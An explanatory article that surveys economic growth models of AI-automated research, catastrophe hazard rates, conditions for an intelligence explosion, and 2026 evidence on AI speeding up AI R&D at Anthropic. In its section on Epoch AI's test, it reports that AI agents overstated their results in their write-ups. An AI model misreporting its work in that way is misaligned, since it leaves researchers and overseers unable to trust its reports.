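# Growth models of AI-driven research: does automation speed up danger and safety alike?

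## How do economists model research, and how do they measure the risk of catastrophe?

Growth models of AI-driven research describe mathematically how technological progress and the economy change when AI systems do some or all of the research. They descend from a branch of economics that took shape around 1990, which treats technological progress as something people produce on purpose, with labour and money, rather than taking it as given, as older growth models did. A smaller and more recent literature adds the risk of catastrophe to these models. Research yields both vaccines and ways to engineer pathogens, so it is not obvious whether faster research raises or lowers the odds of a catastrophe.

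Most of the argument depends on an equation for how research effort turns into technology and a mathematical method for adding up danger over time.

### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of ideas already found. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the field, use the standard form:

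dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, which growth economists usually measure by how much a worker can produce with it. R is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The model's main results depend on the two exponents.

The exponent λ measures how the number of new ideas per year changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, for example, twice as many researchers find only 41 percent more ideas a year. A value above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive.

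The exponent φ describes what old ideas do to the search for new ones. A positive φ means that they help, as the microscope helped biology. A negative φ means that earlier researchers have already picked the easy discoveries and left the hard ones, and that this outweighs the help. For growth, though, the value to watch is 1 and not 0. Dividing both sides of the equation by A, to get the growth rate g, shows why:

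g = θ · R^λ · A^(φ−1)

When φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, and a research workforce of fixed size produces slower and slower percentage growth as technology advances. That is the exact sense in which ideas "get harder to find". It holds even for φ between 0 and 1, where each researcher finds more than a predecessor did, but not enough more to keep pace with the growing stock. At φ = 1 a fixed workforce sustains constant growth. Above 1 growth feeds on itself. In the case Trammell and Korinek work through, φ = 2, a technology that doubles in the first year doubles again in the next six months and again in the three after that, and the equation has it reaching infinity at the end of year two. (Nothing real does that, of course. An infinite answer means that some limit the model leaves out has taken over.)

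If φ is below 1, what keeps growth going? More researchers. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate g can stay constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(φ−1) falls. The first grows at rate λn and the second shrinks at rate (1−φ)g, so λn = (1−φ)g, and the long-run growth rate is

g = λn / (1−φ)

The path is stable. If technology runs ahead of it, growth slows until effort catches up, and if technology falls behind, growth quickens. New Things Under the Sun (2022), a website that reviews research on innovation, offers the same result without equations. Picture technology as a staircase on which each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, it doubles every century, and civilisation climbs one step a century, indefinitely. Raise that growth to 1.4 percent and the pace becomes two steps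 a century. Stop it, and every step takes twice as long as the last. (Machines that invent would loosen this tie to population, because a richer economy can build more of them.)

### Romer, Jones and the evidence

Paul Romer's 1990 model, the starting point for this literature, sets both exponents to 1. The growth rate is then θR, so a country that doubles its researchers permanently doubles its growth rate. Romer considered whether a larger stock of knowledge makes discovery harder, but saw no sign of this in recent history.

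Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this predicted "scale effect" conflicts with data from industrialised economies, and proposed a version of Romer's model, with φ below 1, that fits the data. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth. Growth still comes from research, but it lasts only while research effort keeps growing. In the long run that depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A one-time increase in research effort makes growth permanently faster in Romer's model, whereas in Jones's, growth speeds up and then returns to its old rate, leaving technology permanently more advanced than it would have been.

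The size of the increase depends on one number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows steadily, r equals λ/(1−φ), so the long-run growth rate is r times n. If r is one third, doubling technology takes eight times the cumulative research, and permanently doubling the research workforce eventually raises technology by about 26 percent.

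The best-known attempt to measure this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity, which Romer's model implies should stay constant. Across the industries, products and firms they examined, research effort rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply. Their main example is computer chips. The density of components on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as it did in the early 1970s. This means the number of researchers had to double about every eleven years, over some four and a half decades, to keep the rate of progress steady. Trammell and Korinek use the same work to estimate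 φ at about −2.

These two figures imply very different returns. Chip density doubled roughly 22 times over the period, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. If λ is 1, r is about 5 for chips, whereas a φ of −2 gives an r of one third. Ideas are "getting harder to find" in both cases, since φ is below 1, but a doubling of research produces about fifteen times as many doublings in the first case as in the second. An estimate of r therefore applies to one technology and one measure of progress, and using it for another is risky.

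Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, go further and dispute the inference that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues observed growth, not ideas, and assumed that the two move together one for one. Fort and colleagues matched US patents to census records covering private employers from 1977 to 2021, and tested separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Patents per dollar of inflation-adjusted research spending rose. Firms' patenting also became more responsive to their own research budgets. A 10 percent increase in spending went with about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The part of growth that patents do not account for declined.

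Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect stand-in for ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth may never be patented. The estimates are also correlations. Still, the result should lower confidence in any value of φ inferred from growth statistics. This may not matter much for forecasting output, since the same growth takes more research either way. It matters more for studying risk, because a discovery can be dangerous without appearing in productivity figures.

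### The hazard rate

Economists measure the risk of catastrophe with the hazard rate, δ, a tool from survival statistics. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply it to human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, but the arithmetic is the same for any event that can happen only once.

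Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, X. The probability of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe is e^(−X), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). For example, a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the previous months. The probability of catastrophe is close to X when X is small, but falls further below it as X grows. An X of 1 means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, and an X of 3 means 95 percent.

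Over an unlimited future, there is a chance of avoiding catastrophe only if X is finite. Any constant hazard rate, however small, makes X grow without limit, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a rate of one in a thousand per year, X reaches 1 after a thousand years and keeps growing. If the rate instead starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, X never exceeds about 0.14, and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is roughly 13 percent. In this framework, a long future requires a hazard rate that eventually keeps falling, and falls fast enough to keep X finite.

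Unlike chip density, the hazard rate of human extinction can't be measured, because extinction has never happened. The risk from natural causes can at least be estimated from a long record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 per year, based on the history of natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. No such record exists for human-made dangers. The values of δ in models of technological risk are assumptions or somebody's judgement, and the models can mostly show only the direction in which X moves when something else changes.

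### State risk and transition risk

That direction depends on where the danger comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* briefly explains the distinction.

State risk accrues for as long as a technology or situation exists. For example, living on a flood plain for twenty years carries about twice the cumulative hazard of living there for ten. Asteroids also pose a state risk, as does a world in which several governments know how to build nuclear weapons. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from each new step. Someone who eats ten unfamiliar species of wild mushroom in a month runs much the same total risk as someone who tries one a year for a decade, because each new species adds risk regardless of the time between meals. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell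 and Aschenbrenner give two technological examples: work in a virology laboratory at the frontier of the field, and building an AI system whose effects are immediate but unknown beforehand.

Pure state risk makes the hazard rate δ depend on A, the level of technology, while transition risk makes it depend on dA/dt, the speed at which technology changes. Under transition risk, ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent chance of disaster add up to an X of about 0.1 whether they take one year or a hundred. Spreading them out lowers δ in any given year but reduces X only if the extra time makes each experiment safer. Under state risk, X grows with each year spent waiting at a dangerous level of technology.

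Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. Creating a new pathogen is a dangerous step, and once the recipe is public, the danger persists for as long as people can follow it. People disagree about the relative size of the two risks. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it, and so thought fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. Someone more worried about existing weapons and pathogens could accept the same definitions and favour faster progress.

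### Two kinds of acceleration

"Faster research" is also ambiguous. A sector-neutral acceleration speeds up every kind of technology, including safety, in the same proportion, while an uneven one speeds up some kinds more than others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that governments can often speed up or delay particular technologies, and that backing vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the overall pace of research.

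A made-up example shows how much the risk can depend on which research speeds up. Suppose that someone will be able to engineer a certain pathogen ten years from now, and that a vaccine against it will arrive in year twelve. During the gap, the hazard rate is 1 percent a month. Over two years, X comes to 0.24, which means a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. If all research doubles in speed, the dates become year five and year six, the gap shrinks to one year, and the chance falls to 11 percent. If only the pathogen research doubles in speed, the gap runs from year five to year twelve, and the chance is 57 percent. The example assumes pure state risk. If all the danger came from first making the pathogen, neither acceleration would change the total risk.

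In much of the literature on growth and catastrophe, economists compare growth with a standstill that they assume is perfectly safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption because risky technologies already exist, and look for the growth rate that minimizes cumulative hazard. AI makes the problem pressing because it may greatly speed up research, and may do so unevenly. The questions are then whether hazards and safeguards speed up in the same proportion, and whether total risk falls or rises.

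## What happens to growth when machines do the research?

In the models described so far, people do the research, so the growth in their numbers limits how fast technology can grow in the long run. AI loosens that limit, because a company that makes an AI program twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. How much growth speeds up depends on how much further research each advance makes possible and how much of the work still needs people.

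### Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software while the stock of compute, M, stays the same. A now stands for the efficiency of that software, meaning how much research work it does per unit of compute. Research effort R is then M times A, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = θ · (M·A)^λ · A^φ = θ · M^λ · A^(λ+φ)

Better software now counts twice: it adds to the stock of ideas, as before, and it also enlarges the research workforce. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

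g = θ · M^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates as A rises if λ + φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same condition as r > 1, since r = λ/(1−φ). Doubling A doubles the research workforce, which yields r further doublings of A. If r is above 1, each doubling of A therefore adds more than enough research effort to produce the next one.

When λ is 0.6, a small change in φ can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. If φ is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If φ is 0.3, r is about 0.86, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent. The table gives the timing if the first doubling takes a year.

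| | φ = 0.5, r = 1.2 | φ = 0.3, r ≈ 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| First five doublings | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| First ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Next ten doublings | 3.7 years | 27.9 years |

The two cases reach their fifth doubling only about seventeen months apart, and someone living through either one could easily mistake it for the other. Yet just before the end of year fifteen, the equation takes A to infinity in the first case, while in the second A has grown about 1,500-fold and its growth is slowing.

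More chips would help in both cases. Doubling M raises the growth rate by about half, since 2^0.6 is 1.52, but this one-time increase can't turn a slowdown into a lasting acceleration. Steady growth in compute helps more. If M grows at a rate m and r is below 1, technology settles at a growth rate of r·m/(1−r), which is six times m when φ = 0.3. In Jones's model with human researchers, the same parameters gave 0.86 times the growth rate of the workforce. So a feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion can still multiply growth several times over, as long as compute keeps growing.

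Full automation of research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. In the case with φ = 0.3, machines design better machines, but progress still slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 and thought one would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

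### How seriously to take the infinity

A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a finite date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the fixed-compute model above and asks what a real research process would need to behave like that. The equation treats feedback as continuous, so every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

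If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite, however large the gains per round. Ord shows that a singularity requires both that rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and that A grows without bound over those rounds.

An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, satisfies both conditions. If AI systems do the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years. Suppose, however, that nobody can build a new generation of machines in less than a month. The doublings still speed up for nearly four years, but then they come once a month, so growth becomes exponential again, at a factor of about 4,000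 a year.

So the floor rules out a singularity but still allows very fast growth. Ord expects roughly four stages: growth at a human pace, a period in which the growth rate climbs as machines shorten the rounds, very fast exponential growth, and a plateau as the technology nears some limit. Ord also stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would pack a decade of progress into each year.

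Ord's other objection is to the form of the equation. With a power of A on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But if dA/dt is proportional to A · log A, growth accelerates forever and A is still finite at every date. This could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each one's output rose slightly, with the logarithm of their total number. Whether a singularity lies ahead therefore depends on how dA/dt changes with A at levels not yet reached, which measurements over the range so far can't settle. An estimate of r slightly above 1 is evidence that growth is accelerating now, but only weak evidence about whether it will end in a singularity.

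In the fixed-compute model, the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent, so Ord calls it a labour explosion. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but there is no agreed scale of intelligence to use in an equation for that.

### Tasks that only people can do

Full automation is an extreme assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (first circulated in 2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They divide the production of goods, and then research, into many tasks. People do each task until machines take it over. The effect on growth depends mostly on how the tasks combine.

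Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. Total research effort is

R = ( ∫ x_i^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

where x_i is the amount of task i that gets done. Take a research project with two equally important halves, coding and running experiments, and let AI raise the amount of coding a hundredfold while the experiments stay as they were. At σ = 2 the project's output rises about thirtyfold. At σ = 1 it rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5 it does not quite double, and infinite coding would not get it past two. With σ below 1 the tasks are complements, and whatever nobody can speed up becomes the bottleneck. (Economists know this as Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed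 that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy.)

Aghion and colleagues first consider a one-time increase in the share of research tasks that machines do. If σ and φ are both below 1, the level of technology ends up permanently higher, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. If σ equals 1, long-run growth is permanently faster. If σ is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, because machines can fully replace researchers and people can always build more machines. One reason they give for treating σ below 1 as the natural case is that research machinery has existed for a long time without growth exploding.

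Next they let automation continue. Suppose that each year machines take over a constant fraction q of the tasks that people still do, so that the human share shrinks towards zero without ever getting there. One might expect explosive growth as the last few percent disappear. Instead, with λ = 1 and the number of researchers growing at rate n, growth settles at

g = ( q/(1−σ) + n ) / (1−φ)

This is Jones's formula with one term added. The machine-run tasks become so abundant that they stop limiting output, which then depends on the tasks humans still do. Automation also speeds up those tasks, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. With σ = 0.5 and q at 2 percent a year, a research workforce of constant size has the same effect as one growing by 4 percent a year. Growth is faster than it would be without AI, but it stays steady.

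The same logic applies to wages and profits. In their simulation of an economy that approaches full automation of goods production this way, labour still earns about two thirds of income in the long run, because the few tasks left to humans are essential and expensive.

Growth does explode in the model if machines take over every research task. Research then uses capital instead of people, a richer economy builds more capital, and the result is a singularity whenever φ is above zero. That is the condition r > 1 again, since Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1 here. Accumulating machines play the part that software efficiency played in the fixed-compute case. With σ exactly equal to 1, even partial automation can be enough: in one of their examples φ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and growth explodes provided that technology raises output strongly enough.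 (The published proof contained a mistake, which Philip Trammell found and repaired. The result stands.)

They do not think full automation guarantees accelerating growth, though. If the easy discoveries are running out, AI may be better than people at making discoveries without increasing the number left to make. With φ at −2, as Trammell and Korinek estimate, even fully automated research slows down. Physical limits could also constrain growth. Computers have become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations, limited by the laws of thermodynamics, have improved only modestly. Economic growth has not accelerated over that period, which is what one would expect if energy and other hard-to-improve inputs are essential.

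### Weak links in the whole economy

How much could such bottlenecks hold back growth in practice? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft whose numbers they call preliminary, begin with a deliberately absurd case. Let AI perform some set of tasks infinitely well and leave everything else alone. If those tasks now account for a share s of all spending, output rises by a factor of

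( 1/(1−s) )^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely good software adds about 2 percent to output. If AI did cognitive work worth a third of the economy infinitely well, output would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. These numbers are striking partly because the calculation assumes that nobody whose job disappears moves to one of the remaining tasks, and that nobody spends the extra income on research.

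Jones and Tonetti's full model includes a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output funds more research. They use historical data to set the speed of this loop, and estimate that since 1950 the productivity of machines at their tasks in US private business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. Automating a task helps because it moves the task from a slowly improving worker to a quickly improving machine.

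Whether growth explodes depends on a single number, the strength of the whole loop, here called b. It is r, which they set at one third, multiplied by the effect of ideas on income, including the extra machines that a richer economy builds. In the case where the share of human tasks dwindles towards zero without reaching it, b below 1 gives steady growth in the long run at a rate of

g = b·n / (1−b)

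where n is population growth. With the historical values for private business, b is about 0.95, and with n at 1 percent the economy heads for growth of 19 percent a year. It gets there extremely slowly. Growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The destination is also very sensitive to b: at 0.90 it would be 9 percent a year.

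Jones and Tonetti then assume that every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, which raises b to about 2. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, nears 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks. If they must always do 3 percent of them, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the version based on private business, whether the last 3 percent are ever automated makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

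Much of this rests on estimates from ChatGPT. Nobody has kept records of which tasks machines did in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on the advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

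In the model, research and the rest of the economy also automate together, because ideas are made from the same goods that people consume. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that AI companies worry about most, in which AI takes over AI research years before it can do physical work such as rewiring a house. Weak links also slow the benefits of AI without necessarily slowing its dangers; *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that someone who wants to do harm need only break one link.

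### Feedback between kinds of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the case in which software research is automated first. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model with several research sectors instead of one. The sectors form an innovation network, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers.

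Automating research strengthens two kinds of feedback. One is technological, where progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others, which in turn speeds up the first. The other is economic, where better technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when these loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns in each field.

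A made-up example with two sectors shows why the feedback loops should be counted together. Suppose AI does all the research on software, and each doubling of software efficiency leads to only 0.8 of a further doubling. On its own, software progress would die out. But suppose each doubling of software also leads to half a doubling in chip performance, and each doubling of chips leads to a further 0.3 of a doubling in chips and 0.3 of a doubling in software. The feedback from chips to chips raises the half doubling to 0.5/(1−0.3), or about 0.71, which adds about 0.21 of a doubling in software. The total is 0.8 + 0.21 = 1.01, just over the threshold of 1, although neither sector could have crossed it alone.

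Cunningham and colleagues give the general recipe for a single technology. For each path by which a higher A raises dA/dt, multiply the elasticities along it, an elasticity being the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Then add up the paths. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum exceeds 1. In the fixed-compute model the direct path contributes φ and the path through AI labour contributes λ, which gives λ + φ > 1 again. The elasticities need not stay constant, so a loop can be strong enough for a while and then weaken when people, chips or data run short. (By their rough calculation the loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger.)

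Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The six-year result is very different from the slow acceleration that Jones and Tonetti find with their historical values, but the two papers address different questions. Davidson and colleagues start from the point when software research is already fully automated, while Jones and Tonetti start from the present economy and let automation advance at a pace based on the past. The two results could both be right, in which case nearly everything depends on how soon AI can do all of software research and how much help it gets from other fields.

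### More AI researchers or more capable ones

The fixed-compute model treats research effort as M times A, which oddly implies that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace any stronger one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli compares this to supposing that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress that A combines.

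Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute supplies on the tasks that AI can already do. Capability, F, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both improve as the general level of AI technology, A, rises. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks left to people, 1−F, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and the tasks are complements, with σ below 1. Growth then explodes only if both of these hold:

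efficiency returns = λη / (1−φ) > 1

capability returns = λμ / ( (1−σ)(1−φ) ) > 1

When η = 1, the efficiency condition reduces to r > 1. The capability condition is new, and a surplus on one condition can't make up for a shortfall on the other.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability improves slowly, AI systems do much more work on the tasks they can already do. The tasks left to humans become the bottleneck and growth slows, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If capability improves quickly but efficiency improves slowly, AI can do nearly everything, but the fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each. Tadepalli likens efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's model. Without enough of them, the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas, however capable each researcher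 is.

In this model, growth can explode even though people always keep some share of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues also kept some tasks for people but found steady growth, because they had machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, whatever else was happening. Tadepalli ties automation to the level of technology, so faster progress brings faster automation, which speeds up progress in turn. Jones and Tonetti make a similar assumption and also find that growth can explode while a dwindling share of work stays with people. Essential human tasks therefore don't guarantee steady growth. The outcome depends on whether the human share shrinks on a fixed schedule or faster and faster as the technology improves, and on whether it stops shrinking at some point above zero.

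Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 and the capability returns at 3.45. At face value, both conditions hold, though the one for efficiency barely does. The inputs are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, growth exploded in 49 percent of the draws, which Tadepalli says is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since it held in 80 percent of the draws.

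The high figure for capability depends on how Tadepalli measures F. No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so the estimate starts from the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It then assumes that tasks become rarer with length in a regular way, so that each doubling of this length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Tadepalli fitted that pattern to 96 software and research tasks. If real research contains a larger core of very long projects, or of work that no one would describe as a task with a length, capability returns are lower than 3.45. The figure also depends on σ, and existing estimates for compute and labour in AI research range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution.

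Compute in this model means only the chips that run the AI researchers. AI companies also need chips to train new systems and run experiments, but Tadepalli leaves out both uses. If experiments are a bottleneck, a larger and more capable workforce of AI researchers could spend much of its time waiting for results, even with both returns above 1.

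## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The growth models above take the share of research that AI does as given. A few companies hold most of the data needed to measure how large that share is today and how much it speeds up progress. In the second half of 2026, one of them let outsiders examine its data.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and saw data on training and compute, including results from models Anthropic had not yet released.

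The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, created the original index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on Anthropic's version 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that capabilities now improve about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

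METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The simplest reading is that if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. People still run the research and use the models mostly as assistants.

METR gives two reasons the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

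Readers cannot check much of this themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent figure. They also have to rely on it for the finding that nothing in algorithms, compute or data seems likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, in which METR says it has little confidence.

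Anthropic had earlier estimated its own acceleration at a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR doesn't seem to have found what it expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) notes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

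### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

Anthropic's employees give a much larger estimate. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. It had already objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). People are also bad at judging their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools reduced programmers' productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, they estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between perceived and real gains, gave the lowest estimates of any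 group.

Even if the twelvefold gain is real, progress might only double, because the gain shrinks at each step between one person's work and a better model.

A researcher's total output grows less than the amount of code they write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate what such an increase implies for research. If the code is as good and as concise as before, the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. One reader of Kwa's note said that, in their experience, easier coding allows more product ideas to be tested, but good ones turn up about as often as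 before.

Tadepalli derives a ceiling that applies here. If AI does a share F of research tasks with unlimited compute, and people move to the remaining tasks, total research capacity is at most

1 / (1−F)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. When AI does half the tasks, the ceiling is 2 if the tasks combine in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and 4 if σ is 0.5. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At F = 0.26 and σ = 0.5 the ceiling is only 1.8. A twelvefold gain would have to come mostly from help with work that people still lead.

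Research needs chips as well as people, which reduces the gain further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share and σ = 1 between labour and compute, making staff 12 times as productive multiplies total research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. With σ = 0.5, it multiplies research effort by only 1.4.

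Finally, capability comes from both better software and more training compute, and growth in training compute has not sped up. If software efficiency normally triples each year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, both in line with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, then software supplies about 42 percent of progress. Making software progress 2.3 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a 1.4-fold software speedup would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

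A twelvefold gain in researchers' individual productivity can easily speed up overall progress by only 20 to 50 percent, which is less than METR's central estimate.

If METR is right, either software accounts for well over 42 percent of progress or something besides staff productivity improved too. The 1.5 becomes 1.8 with the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list for software, a tenfold gain each year.

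### What AI cannot yet do alone

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI can replace researchers, as opposed to speeding them up (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

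The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent new methods.

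This is only one technique, and a published success is a demanding standard, since most human attempts at a new method also fail. However, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from a second test. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Both tests are consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists researchers. They also suggest that people still contribute something essential, probably by choosing what to try, and that the speedup at Anthropic does not yet come from the fully automated loop described in the growth models.

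### Estimating the returns to research

With compute fixed, that loop would speed up by itself only if r, the returns to research, exceeds 1. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This works as long as progress is roughly steady.

Both numbers are hard to pin down. Cunningham and colleagues take a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and a threefold yearly growth in staff and experimental compute, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the threshold. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. Keeping their figure for inputs, these imply very different returns:

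| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
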